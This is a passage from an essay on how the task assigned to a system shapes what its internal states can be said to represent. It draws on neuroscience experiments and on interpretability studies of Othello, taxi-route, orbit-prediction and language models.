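The task can also change how the values of a feature are arranged. In *Goal-seeking compresses neural codes for space in the human hippocampus*, Muhle-Karbe, Sheahan and colleagues (2023) had 27 people steer a figure through four connected rooms arranged in a square. Each room contained a boulder, and two of the boulders hid rewards. At the start of each trial, a picture showed participants who had learned the rule whether the rewards were in rooms side by side or one above the other. If the picture meant "one above the other" and the boulder in the south-west room hid nothing, the rewards had to be in the two eastern rooms.

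People who prefer one route would spend more time in some rooms, and this could look like an effect of the goal. Muhle-Karbe and colleagues therefore had a computer take over for part of each trial and move the figure, usually somewhere unhelpful. This evened out the time spent in each room under the two rules.

They then compared the patterns of brain activity for the four rooms. If an area represented only location, neighbouring rooms would have similar patterns, and the four patterns would form the same square under both rules. Prefrontal and parietal areas came fairly close to this, though the parietal square was somewhat squashed before people reached a room with a reward. In the hippocampus and the orbitofrontal cortex, an area behind the eyes, the squashing was the main effect. The patterns for the north and south rooms moved closer together when the rewards were one above the other,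 and those for the east and west rooms did so when the rewards were side by side. This effect was absent before people reached the first boulder, when they couldn't yet know where to go. People whose hippocampal patterns were more squashed also tended to choose the correct room first more often, with a correlation of 0.43.

The difference between north and south is still relevant to the task, so it would be wrong to say that these areas discarded an irrelevant distinction. Suppose you find a reward in the north-east room, and you know that the other reward is directly above or below it. You need to know that you are in a northern room to work out that you should go south.

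Muhle-Karbe and colleagues' model explains the compression without any such loss. It assumes that the activity mixes the person's present location with their destination. Suppose north has a value of 1 and south a value of −1, and the present location contributes three quarters of the signal and the destination one quarter. Someone in the north heading south has a signal of 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5, and someone in the south heading north has a signal of −0.5. The gap between north and south has therefore shrunk from 2 to 1. The east–west gap does not change, because a person travelling north or south keeps the same east–west position.

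An analyst who listed only present location as a feature would treat the goal's contribution as a distortion of the map. Changing the task exposes the missing feature, because the distortion rotates by 90 degrees when the rule changes. But scanner measurements combine the activity of many neurons, so the experiment can't show whether single neurons represent both places or separate groups of neurons represent each.

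### When the task is not the only thing that changes

A task change is informative only if other things stay the same, which is hard to arrange with an animal that moves around. In *Distance Mapping and Variable-Specific Geometry of Goal-Relevant Frames in the Retrosplenial Cortex*, Chen and colleagues recorded from a region of the rat brain that links several navigation systems. In one task, five rats had to find an unmarked circle 20 centimetres across, wait there for two seconds, and then look for a food pellet that dropped somewhere in the arena. In the other, they simply searched for scattered pellets.

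| Neurons that varied with | Finding the hidden circle | Searching for pellets |
|---|---|---|
| The compass direction of the rat's head | 76 of 463 (16.4%) | 35 of 464 (7.5%) |
| The direction of the nearest wall, relative to the rat's head | 80 of 463 (17.3%) | 86 of 464 (18.5%) |

A rat looking for an unmarked place can use a sense of direction anchored to a landmark, so the first row is what we would expect from the task-relevance criterion. The activity of 13.4% of the neurons also varied with the rat's distance from the hidden circle. The population as a whole tracked distances to points on the circle's side of the arena better than to points on the other side. This bias was absent when the rats were searching for pellets.

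However, the rats searched for pellets in a different arena, which was sometimes square instead of round, so a difference between the tasks might come from the arenas. The rats also moved differently, slowing down as they approached the circle. A reviewer whose comments accompany the paper suspects that many of the "distance" neurons respond to speed, and suggests making the rats run through the circle instead of stopping. Neurons that track speed should then change their response near the goal, while neurons that track distance should not.

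Chen and colleagues tried to exclude such explanations. They simulated neurons that responded to things like speed, head direction and nearby walls, but not to the distance from the goal, and gave them the real rats' paths. The simulated neurons carried less information about distance than the real ones, and showed no bias towards the goal's side. This makes it less likely that the rats' paths alone produced the result, but the simulation can only rule out the kinds of response the researchers included.

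In *Active pursuit gates egocentric coding in Retrosplenial Cortex*, Saldanha, Bjerke and colleagues (2026) recorded from the same region while rats chased a moving bait. As the title indicates, signals about direction relative to the animal's body depended on pursuit, whereas the comparable signals in the table hardly changed with the task. The two results don't have to conflict. A rat chasing a bait constantly needs to know where the bait is relative to itself, but a rat looking for a hidden circle may have no more use for the direction of the nearest wall than a rat looking for pellets. "Direction relative to the body" covers several features, so an analyst has to say which one the task makes relevant.

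Even when the picture on a screen stays the same, changing the task may change what people see. In *Centering cognitive neuroscience on task demands and generalization*, Nau, Schmid and colleagues (2024) note that instructions affect how people move their eyes. They recommend varying several parts of an experiment at once and checking which results carry over. For the rats, this could mean running both tasks in both arenas. If, in each arena, more neurons tracked head direction during the search for the circle than during the other task, the arena's shape could not explain the difference.

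### Networks trained on a known task

An engineer who trains a network knows exactly which answers the training rewarded, whereas nobody can be certain what task a rat thinks it is doing. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) trained networks to classify artificial pictures and controlled which features predicted the right answer. For example, a network might have to name the shape of an object while the object's colour and texture varied independently.

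Training strengthened the relevant features but only partly suppressed the irrelevant ones. Many features were also decodable before training, when the network had random connections and no task. A decoder's score on the trained network should therefore be compared with its score on the untrained one. Suppose a decoder can identify colour 90% of the time in the untrained network and 60% of the time after the network has learned to name shapes, where guessing would give 10%. Training has made colour harder to recover, although the 60% score alone could look like evidence that colour helps the network name shapes.

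Hermann and Lampinen also examined what happens when two features predict the answer equally well, the case that the task-relevance criterion can't resolve. The networks mostly came to represent one of them, usually the one that had been easier to decode before training. Sometimes an easy feature that predicted the answer only moderately well even suppressed a harder one that predicted it better. Ranking those two features by their relevance to the task would put the harder one first.

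Features that matter equally to a task may not be equally prominent in a network's internal states either. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), Lampinen, Chan and Hermann trained networks to report several features of each input, all equally important to the task. The networks learned to report all of them well, but features that were simpler or learned earlier accounted for more of the variance in the networks' internal states. A feature may therefore account for most of a state's variance because it was easy to learn.

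*Representation biases*, a 2025 follow-up by Lampinen and colleagues, shows how this can mislead people who compare systems. Many methods measure distances between a system's internal states for different inputs, and a dominant feature strongly affects those distances. So two networks that share one simple feature may look very similar even if they handle the complex features differently. The four-rooms analysis also used distances between patterns, so the size of the compression doesn't measure how much the goal mattered to people's choices. The correlation with their performance is better evidence about that.

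As an extreme case, the follow-up discusses *homomorphic encryption*, a technique for calculating with encrypted numbers. A computer can add two encrypted numbers without decrypting them, and whoever has the key can decrypt the result to get the correct sum. The computer's internal states look random to anyone without the key, so a decoder would find nothing in them about the numbers, even though the calculation is about those numbers.

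The opposite mistake, finding a property and assuming that the task needs it, is more common. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2021) tested for it in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* by training models to predict whether one sentence follows from another, using sets of examples in which some grammatical property never varied. If every example is in the past tense, for instance, tense can't help a model predict the answer. Probes could still recover such properties from the trained models. Much of the information came from the pretrained word vectors that the models started with. In artificial tasks, the models also retained properties that the researchers had added as random noise.

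The task-relevance criterion would exclude such properties. But an analyst can't infer the task from what a decoder finds, even in a system with no evolutionary history and only one explicit goal.

### Information that behaviour does not reflect

Before intervening on a brain, researchers can check whether the information they decode is related to people's behaviour. Grootswagers, Cichy and Carlson (2018) did this in *Finding decodable information that can be read out in behaviour*. They fitted decoders to brain scans to find the areas whose activity distinguished categories of objects. A decoder of this type draws a boundary between two sets of activity patterns. If the brain used a similar boundary to categorise objects, people should be quicker to categorise objects whose patterns are further from it.

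Information about category was present throughout the visual areas, but only some of it predicted behaviour. The link to behaviour was strongest towards the front of the ventral temporal cortex, on the underside of the brain. An analyst who used only decoding would have concluded that many more areas represent category.

A match with behaviour doesn't prove that the brain uses the information. Pohl and colleagues describe two kinds of activity that could match behaviour without contributing to a decision. One is activity that has spread from an area that does contribute. The other is activity in areas that monitor what the person is doing and receive information about the choice after it is made. Motor signals that reflect a choice can feed back even into early visual areas.

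Keeping the stimulus constant ensures that neural activity and a viewer's report don't agree just because both depend on the stimulus. In a study by Bradley and colleagues that Pohl and colleagues discuss, the moving image of a transparent cylinder could appear to rotate in either direction. The apparent direction switched by itself while the image stayed the same, and the activity of neurons in the middle temporal area, a visual area that responds to motion, predicted which direction the viewer would report. The activity and the report could still both depend on another, unrecorded state.

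Information that doesn't predict one behaviour may still be used for another. For example, a brain area whose activity doesn't predict how fast someone names a cup might help them grasp it, and an experiment that measures only naming would miss this.

### Stimulating and silencing neurons

The best-known intervention on a visual representation also used moving dots. Salzman and colleagues (1990) passed small electric currents into the middle temporal area while monkeys judged which way the dots were moving. Neurons that prefer the same direction lie close together there, so a current can excite many of them at once. Pohl and colleagues report that the stimulation biased the monkeys' answers towards the direction those neurons preferred.

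Researchers can express the bias as an amount of motion. Suppose a monkey answers "up" 50% of the time when the dots have no overall direction, and 70% of the time when a tenth of them move up together. If stimulation raises its "up" answers to 70% when the dots have no overall direction, the stimulation has had the same effect on its answers as a tenth of the dots moving up.

The direction of the effect makes this good evidence about content. Chemically damaging the same area in monkeys, and magnetically suppressing the corresponding area in people, specifically impaired motion perception. This shows that the area contributes to judging motion, but leaves open which neurons represent which direction. Exciting the neurons that prefer upward motion produces more "up" answers, as it should if the brain uses the information they carry about direction.

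Even so, "up" answers could increase because the current made the monkey more likely to look up. An experimenter could check by having the monkey report upward motion with a glance to the left on some days and to the right on others. If the current increased "up" answers in both cases, the increase would be much harder to explain as an effect on the muscles or on a movement plan. The two colour tasks with different targets served the same purpose for Tafazoli and colleagues' decoders.

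Most interventions disturb more than the signal they are meant to test. In the prefrontal recordings, single neurons varied with motion, colour, the question and the choice, so a current that excited them would disturb all four signals. To change only the colour signal, an experimenter would have to push the activity of the whole population along the colour pattern. In the example where activity drifts back to a line, such a push would change the answer when the question was about colour but have no lasting effect when it was about motion. An experiment that used only motion trials would therefore wrongly suggest that nothing uses the colour signal.

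*A multiplexed striatal architecture for generalized spatial goal progress* (2026) combines a change of task with interventions. In rats travelling to goals that kept changing, activity in the nucleus accumbens, a region deep in the forebrain, varied with the distance to the goal as a fraction of the whole journey. The signal appeared when the rats had to remember where the goal was, but not when a cue guided them to it. It therefore probably does not simply reflect motivation, since the rats presumably wanted to reach the goal in both cases. The signal persisted when the researchers silenced the hippocampus and a neighbouring region, but it depended on input from cells that release dopamine. Without that input, the rats also targeted the goal less accurately.

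The silencing experiments show where the signal doesn't come from, which decoding could not have shown. The loss of accuracy is harder to interpret because dopamine also affects movement, learning and motivation, so removing it may have disrupted more than the distance signal.

A null result is also ambiguous. If only the rough walls in a maze smell of pine, silencing the neurons that carry information about how the walls feel may have no effect, because the rat can go by the smell. The rat may still have used those neurons before they were silenced. The experimenter could mask the smell and repeat the test, or silence both signals together.

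### Choosing what to measure

An experimenter who intervenes on a state still needs a description of the task, because they have to decide which effects of the change to observe, and that decision depends on the task.

In the earlier example, a rat can take a corridor for 2 units of food or climb a wall for 10 if it is rough and −4 if it is smooth. Half the walls are rough. If one group of neurons carries perfect information about the texture, and the rat uses it to get as much food as possible on average, then an experimenter who silences the group will see the rat climb every time, because that is its best option when it doesn't know the texture.

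| What the experimenter measures | Neurons intact | Neurons silenced | Apparent effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average food, when climbing is possible | 6 units | 3 units | large |
| Average food, with a lid on the maze | 2 units | 2 units | none |
| Share of nights on which the rat gets the 5 units it needs to survive | 50% | 50% | none |
| How often the rat climbs | 50% | 100% | large |

The neurons and the intervention are the same in every row. In the survival row, the signal changes the rat's behavior only on nights with smooth walls, when the rat can't get enough food either way. Someone who measured only survival would conclude that the rat doesn't use the information, although the last row shows that the information changes half of the rat's choices.

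The result also depends on how later stages respond to the silence. If these neurons normally fire for rough walls and stay quiet for smooth ones, silencing them will make the rat act as though every wall were smooth, not as though it were uncertain. It will take the corridor each time and average 2 units instead of 3. Removing a signal can amount to inserting a false one, so the size of the loss isn't a simple measure of how much the information was worth.

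Experiments on real brains also measure different outcomes. Stimulating the middle temporal area changed which direction monkeys reported. Stimulating the lateral intraparietal area, a later stage, changed how quickly they reported a particular direction. Pohl and colleagues take this as a sign that the area represents the strength of the evidence. Stimulating the frontal eye field increased the information that neurons in a visual area carried about a stimulus. An experimenter who measured only choices could have missed the effect on speed, and no behavioural measure would have shown the effect on the visual neurons.

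Measuring everything would not solve the problem, because any current that makes neurons fire will change something downstream, if only the activity of the next neurons along. If every such change counted as use, nearly all information would count as used, just as nearly everything would count as represented if every correlation counted as representation. To say that a change in behaviour is the *matching* one, an analyst also needs a view about what the behaviour is for. More climbing matches a false signal of roughness only because, for a rat that wants food, climbing is the right response to a rough wall.

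The time span matters for the same reason. Baker and colleagues note that a state may affect behaviour after a delay, through memory, in which case the experimenter should look for an effect on the memory. If a lid covers the maze until tomorrow and the rat can feel the walls only today, silencing the texture neurons now won't make the rat miss any food until the lid comes off, so an experimenter who stops measuring today will record no effect.

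## Applying the criterion to language models

A language model takes in text as a series of *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Developers first train it on a huge collection of text, adjusting its connections to give more probability to the tokens that followed. Many then train it further on people's judgements. Reviewers compare pairs of answers, a second network learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and the model learns to produce answers that the second network scores highly.

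An analyst could therefore describe the model's task as predicting the next token, predicting all the text to come, giving true answers about the world, or earning reward in later training. The same output usually succeeds under all four. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, imagines a case where an output succeeds under some descriptions but not others. A model completes "the capital of Poland is" with "Warsaw". Poland then moves its capital to Kraków, but nobody retrains the model, and for a while most people haven't heard the news and keep writing "Warsaw".

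| Task description | What counts as success | "Warsaw", before the news spreads |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the next token | Giving a high probability to what people write next | correct |
| Predict all the text to come | Giving high probabilities to everything that follows | correct |
| Answer truly | Matching the facts | error |
| Earn reward in later training | Giving the answer that scores highest | correct if the reviewers haven't heard the news |

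The descriptions also differ in which features they make relevant. The difference is easiest to see in small networks trained on artificial languages, where researchers know exactly what generated the text.

### Mine and yours on an Othello board

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move flips any opposing discs caught in a line between the new disc and another of the player's own. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a network to continue lists of legal moves. The training data contained only the names of the squares played, such as "A4", without the board or the rules. The network learned to produce legal moves with high accuracy, and probes could recover the position of the discs from its activations. But these probes had to be non-linear, which suggested that the network did not represent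 the board linearly.

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found that linear probes read the board much more accurately when the squares were labelled relative to the player about to move. With the labels "black", "white" and "empty", linear probes never exceeded 75% accuracy, while non-linear probes reached 98.7%. With the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty", linear probes reached 99.6%.

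The task explains why, because the legality of a move depends only on which discs belong to the player and which to the opponent, as Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023) point out in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*. If we changed the colour of every disc and whose turn it was, the legal moves would be the same, now and for the rest of the game. A disc's colour alone therefore doesn't help determine which moves are legal. A disc is "mine" when its colour matches that of the player to move, much as the rat's food was behind the left door when the light and the tone matched.

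It also explains the score of 75%. On average, about half the squares are empty over a game, so a probe that found every empty square and guessed the colour of every disc would be right roughly three quarters of the time.

The network still carries information about colour, since the non-linear probes could recover it. Colour would be relevant if the network's task were to output whether black or white was ahead. But its task is to predict moves, so the better claim is that it represents each disc as the mover's or the opponent's.

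Interventions support this claim. Nanda and colleagues pushed the network's activations along the probe's direction for "mine" or "yours", as if a disc had changed sides, and compared the network's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The push reduced the average number of wrong or missing moves from 2.72 to 0.10. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, extended the work on Othello to seven language models, including GPT-2, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and found that they learned similar features of the board.

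### Same next token, different future

Predicting one move doesn't always require the whole board. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of a game, the network often computed the legal moves at an earlier layer than the full position. As the board fills after that, each empty square is more likely to be a legal move, so a shortcut may be enough to predict one.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, took networks that had learned to predict moves and trained them further to predict the board. Even when the predicted board was wrong, it often had the same legal moves as the real one. In a second test, they trained networks on small invented datasets about boards and looked at how the networks generalised. The networks tended to treat two boards more alike if the same moves were legal on both. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the networks'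 learning is biased towards legal next moves rather than the board itself.

If the task is to predict a single move, it is not a mistake for a network to treat two boards with the same legal moves as the same. But if the boards permit different moves later, the network will then make mistakes it could have avoided.

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, study this problem with very simple sources of text. One source repeats a 0, a 1 and a random binary digit. If you start reading at an unknown point and see 0 1, the next digit must be the random one. If you see 1 0 instead, the 0 is equally likely to be the random digit, with a 0 to follow, or the fixed 0, with a 1 to follow. Either way, the next digit has a 50% chance of being 0. If it is 0, the digit after that must be 0 in the first case (0 1 0) and 1 in the second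 (1 0 0). A reader who had treated 0 1 and 1 0 as the same would have to guess that digit.

An ideal reader would track the probability that the source is at each point in its cycle. Shai and colleagues call this distribution a *belief state*, and ask whether networks trained only on next-token prediction have internal states that match it. Their best test uses a source that produces two random digits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. This source has 36 belief states, many of which imply the same next-token probabilities.

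A linear regression recovered the belief states from the network's activations. The distances between the recovered states closely matched those between the true belief states (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match). They matched differences in next-token probabilities much less well (R² = 0.31). The network had therefore kept distinctions that made no difference to the next token.

The distinctions were available only in all the layers taken together, not in the last layer or any other single layer. This makes sense if the last layer only has to supply the next token's probabilities. An analyst who probed only that layer might conclude that the network does not represent the more distant future.

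"Next-token prediction" can thus mean making one prediction or making a prediction at every point as the text continues. Training rewards the whole series of predictions. The difference between 0 1 and 1 0 is relevant only to the series. Shai and colleagues note that in a game like Othello, belief states correspond to board positions, so tracking the whole board helps a network predict the whole game.

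The argument is less conclusive for transformers, the type of network behind most language models, than for networks that pass along only a summary of what they have read. A transformer can look back at earlier tokens, so it could in principle work out a distinction later instead of keeping it. Shai and colleagues also didn't test whether the network uses its belief states. Their sources had at most five hidden states and three different tokens.

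Researchers have begun to look for belief states in more realistic text. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) argues that the hidden process in the earlier experiments determines the whole toy language, and proposes a test that plants a hidden variable in natural-looking text. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a search inside large pretrained language models. Only one of the candidate groups of patterns had support from both prediction and intervention, and the paper calls its findings preliminary.

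### Valid turns and a map of Manhattan

A high score for valid next tokens can reveal very little about what a model has learned. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, illustrate this with a version of Connect 4 in which players drop discs into seven columns until all are full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that picks columns at random makes valid moves in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full, even though it carries no information about the board.

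The main experiment used taxi rides in Manhattan. Each ride was a line of text that gave the starting point, the destination and a series of directions such as "N" or "SW". The real map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Some models learned from shortest routes, some from shortest routes on maps with randomly altered distances, and some from random walks.

Vafa and colleagues then tested two implications of a correct map. If two routes lead to the same intersection and have the same destination, the model should allow the same continuations after both, which they call *compression*. If two routes lead to different situations, the model should recognise continuations that are valid after one but not the other, which they call *distinction*. They also forced the models off course by replacing some of their turns with other valid ones.

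| Routes in training | Valid next turns | Compression score | Distinction score (recall) | Valid rides with no detours | With a 10% chance of a detour at each turn | With a 75% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | about 100% | 0.10 | 0.20 | 99% | 8% | 0% |
| Shortest, with altered distances | about 100% | 0.05 | 0.24 | 96% | 3% | 0% |
| Random walks | about 100% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% | 100% | 74% |

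The researchers also tried to draw the map implied by the random-walk model's rides. The map included streets that pointed in impossible directions and passed over other streets. A map drawn from correct rides, with random errors added at the model's error rate, was much closer to the real one. They concluded that even this model was very far from recovering the street map.

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, show that this conclusion was wrong for the random-walk model. They looked at its activations instead of its rides and, for 99.6% of intersections, could identify the taxi's position at least 90% of the time. Probes could also predict with 89% accuracy which intersection a given turn would lead to.

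The model uses this map. Beckmann and colleagues took cases in which the taxi was one turn from its destination and changed the activations to match a different intersection, also one turn from the destination but in another direction. For 94% of the intersections they could test, the model chose the turn that suited the false position more than half the time. They also found a separate signal for the direction of the destination. When they removed it, the model still made valid turns but became much worse at reaching distant destinations.

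The model fails because it sometimes loses track of the taxi's position, even though its map is good. The patterns for thousands of intersections overlap, so when the signal for the true position is weak, noise can make the pattern for another intersection the strongest. The model may then choose a turn that is valid at that intersection but not at the taxi's actual position. Adding the correct position back after every move raised the share of rides without an invalid turn from 91.5% to 97.3% and improved performance with detours.

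These mistakes were most likely on long rides that were still far from their destination, which were very rare in training. Training rides typically began 9 moves from the destination, while half of the test rides began at least 32 moves away. Most of these cases would be left out if an analyst described the task as "continue rides like those in training", but they would count as failures if the task were "get from anywhere in Manhattan to anywhere else".

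The original conclusion holds up better for the two models trained on shortest routes. Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify only 13% of intersections in one and 17% in the other. We would expect this under the task-relevance criterion, because information about where wrong turns lead is of little use to a model trained only on efficient routes. Such a model also does badly when it is forced to take a wrong turn.

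Training to predict the next turn also shaped the better map. Intersections that allow the same turns tend to have similar patterns, so confusing two intersections often causes no immediate error. In a smaller random-walk model, patterns that separated intersections by their legal turns, which helps predict the next turn, appeared earlier in training than patterns that reliably separated individual intersections, which helps predict the turns after that.

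Changing what a model has to predict can also change the map. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) trained models to predict their own next internal state as well as the next token. Beckmann and colleagues found that probes could predict the next intersection 95% of the time from one such model and 82% of the time from an ordinary model of the same size.

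### Orbits without gravity

In another experiment, Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on 10 million solar systems simulated using Newton's laws. It learned to predict the planets' positions almost perfectly (R² above 0.9999), even in solar systems it had not seen, so one might suppose that it had learned something like Newton's laws.

To find out, Vafa and colleagues trained the network further to predict the gravitational force on each planet. The true force is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them. After training on a small sample of true forces from our solar system, the network predicted the rest poorly. The researchers then trained it on forces from many solar systems and looked for formulas that fitted its predictions. They found a different nonsensical formula for each of five samples, including one in which the force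 depended on the cosine of the cosine of a mass. A comparison model that had the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law every time.

The task partly explains this failure. A planet's mass increases both the force on it and its resistance to acceleration, so its own mass makes almost no difference to its path. A network therefore hardly needs the planet's mass to predict positions, though it does need it to calculate the force. The task doesn't explain why three of the five formulas left out distance, which does affect the path.

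*From Kepler to Newton* (2026) finds that transformers can learn a Newtonian model if the training builds in some simple assumptions, such as that nearby positions are similar and that the next position depends mainly on recent ones. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 tokens, so their network had to learn which values were close together. The paper also finds that the kind of model a transformer learns depends on how many earlier observations it is given. This is plausible because a network given a long stretch of an orbit can fit a curve to it, while one given only the last few positions has more need to compute the planet's acceleration. The task description should therefore include the available observations as well as the outcome.

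A network that already predicts positions almost perfectly would gain very little from representing forces. An analyst who describes its task only as "predicting orbits" might still expect it to represent them, because a physicist would use forces to make the same predictions.

### Can a system that handles only text represent the world?

Othello boards and street maps are simple enough for researchers to list every possible situation. With ordinary text, it is harder to tell whether a model is tracking the world or what people write about it.

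Williams discusses a thought experiment by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller in which two people on separate islands exchange messages by telegraph. An octopus taps the cable, learns which signals tend to follow which, and eventually answers in place of one of them. It may reply sensibly to a message about coconuts, but it has never come across a coconut or had any way to connect the signal with one. Bender and Koller think language models are in the same position.

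Some researchers reply that a model's internal states can mirror the structure of the world even if the model has no direct contact with it. For instance, Abdou and colleagues gave language models the names of colours and found that similar colours tended to produce similar activations. Williams warns that this isn't enough. People use the words "violet" and "navy" in similar ways partly because the colours are similar, so the activations may reflect how people use the words and match the colours only as a side effect.

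He sets two conditions for a structure inside a model to represent a structure in the world. Later processing must be sensitive to the internal structure, and its match with the world must help explain the model's success. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick provide some evidence for the first condition. They found that a model answers questions about capitals partly by adding a particular pattern to its activations. When they took this pattern from a question about Poland and added it to activations for China, the model tended towards "Beijing". The effect was unreliable and did not appear in 37% of cases. The cases where it did appear show that the model uses a relation between countries and capitals, but that relation could hold between the places or only between their names.

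The second condition depends on what counts as success, which depends on the task. Williams identifies the task from the model's training, as Shea identifies a system's task functions from what has stabilised its behaviour. The first stage of training strengthens probable continuations, whether or not they are true. Later training with human reviewers can strengthen answers because they are true or helpful. On this view, "Warsaw" remains a success for a model with only the first stage of training but can be a failure for a model with both.

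The first model could still represent more than words, because it might use facts about the world to predict text. If a passage imitates someone who is bad at geography, for example, the model could continue it by starting with the right capital and then replacing it with a wrong answer. Williams suggests an experiment to find out whether a model does this. People mention Australia with Sydney, and Nigeria with Lagos, more often than with their capitals. A researcher could adjust the model's internal states to match either the true capitals or the common pairings more closely, and see which change makes the model more successful.

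His account of later training needs a qualification, because reviewers reward the answers they prefer and the second network only predicts those preferences. If most reviewers thought Sydney was the capital of Australia, training would strengthen the answer "Sydney". Where reviewers can check the facts, truth helps explain which answers they prefer, so "answer truly" is a reasonable description of the task. Where they can't, "give answers that reviewers find convincing" fits the training better, and the model's states may track what sounds convincing.

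### Whether a representation has to contribute to success

Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, doubts that representation should depend on success. Someone who always holds a map of Toronto the wrong way round will reliably get lost, but they still have a map. Yetman proposes that a state represents a feature if it carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state has a role in the mechanism that produces the behaviour.

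This fits the taxi model well, since its internal map doesn't disappear when a ride goes wrong. It also lets Yetman argue that language models rely on representations, not only on memorised text, without first deciding which answers are correct. But an analyst still has to say which behaviour is "related to the feature", and answering "Warsaw" is related both to a city and to a word. Yetman deliberately leaves open whether models represent the world or only text.

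Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, keeps representation tied to the task and sets three conditions: the state must carry information about the feature, the system must use that information, and the state must be able to misrepresent the feature. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) applies the same conditions to a network that judges whether things, such as the expressions on two faces, are the same. If the internal variable for "same" is active when the expressions differ, and the network then gives the wrong label, it is natural to say that the variable misrepresents the faces and that this helps explain the mistake.

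The taxi model meets the third condition even without intervention by researchers. When it fails to track the taxi's location, the strongest pattern corresponds to an intersection where the taxi isn't, and the model may output a turn that would be valid there. This counts as misrepresentation if the task is to follow the streets.

Harding proposes testing for use by intervening on the state and checking whether the model does worse by some chosen measure. Harding is willing to stipulate the task that supplies the measure. Williams objects because he wants a task that doesn't depend on how people interpret the model. I think whether we can stipulate the task depends on the claim we are making. An engineer who wants to explain how a model answers geography questions can stipulate that task and say that they have done so. But someone who claims the model itself is wrong about Poland needs a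 reason to think truth was ever its task, and the obvious place to look for one is its training.

The disagreement also affects claims that different models converge on the same representations. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg et al., 2025) distinguishes a representation's *vehicle*, the pattern inside the model, from its content, which it defines as the task-relevant external condition represented. Comparisons between networks are comparisons of vehicles. A text model and an image model might arrange violet, navy and olive in the same way, although the text model learned from how people use the words and the image model learned from photographs.

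Landau and Keren therefore ask whether it is coherent to assess the content of a model's representations apart from any specific task. If content is the task-relevant condition, it is not coherent. Two models with similar internal patterns may have been trained differently, and so have different tasks.

### One probe finding, reported twice

Williams describes an experiment by Chen and colleagues that shows how the task affects a report. They gave two language models prompts that named cities, and fitted linear probes to predict each city's latitude and longitude from the activations. They then altered the activations and asked the models which country each city was in. Moving the activations away from the correct coordinates made the models' answers much less accurate, while moving them closer made the answers slightly more accurate.

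Suppose an analyst repeats the experiment with 1,000 cities. For 990 of them, most writing places the city where it really is. The other 10 are small places that a much-copied reference book puts in the wrong country, and the model's activations match the book. Under next-token prediction, the analyst could write:

We take the model's task to be predicting the next word in ordinary writing. When a prompt names a city, the activations carry information about its latitude and longitude, and altering the activations changes which country the model names. The activations represent the city's location as people describe it in writing, and they are correct for all 1,000 cities.

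Under truthful answering, the report would be:

We take the model's task to be answering questions about places correctly. When a prompt names a city, the activations carry information about its latitude and longitude, and altering the activations changes which country the model names. The activations therefore represent where the city is. They are wrong for 10 of the 1,000 cities, which explains why the model puts those cities in the wrong country.

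| Claim | Under next-token prediction | Under truthful answering |
|---|---|---|
| The activations carry information about the coordinates | true | true |
| Altering them changes which country the model names | true | true |
| What they represent | where writing places the city | where the city is |
| Number of cities misrepresented | 0 | 10 |
| Effect of moving the 10 to their true coordinates | the model does worse | the model does better |

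The claims about information and about the effect of altering the activations still hold because neither is about success. The content changes because, once someone knows where texts place a city, learning its real position doesn't help them predict the next word. The two contents agree for the 990 ordinary cities, so a probe tested only on those couldn't distinguish them. The last row is Williams's proposed experiment on a small scale. To distinguish the contents, the analyst must measure the probability of the words people actually write in the first case and whether the answer is true in the second.

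Chen and colleagues measured truth, but their two models had been trained only to predict text. On Williams's view, the analyst should therefore have measured probability, and only the first report describes the models' own task. An analyst who follows Harding could still publish the second report, as long as it states the task as an assumption. If a developer later trained the same models with reviewers who checked the answers against an atlas, the second report would more plausibly describe the models' own task. The analyst would then have to run the probe again, because the new training might have changed the results for the 10 cities.
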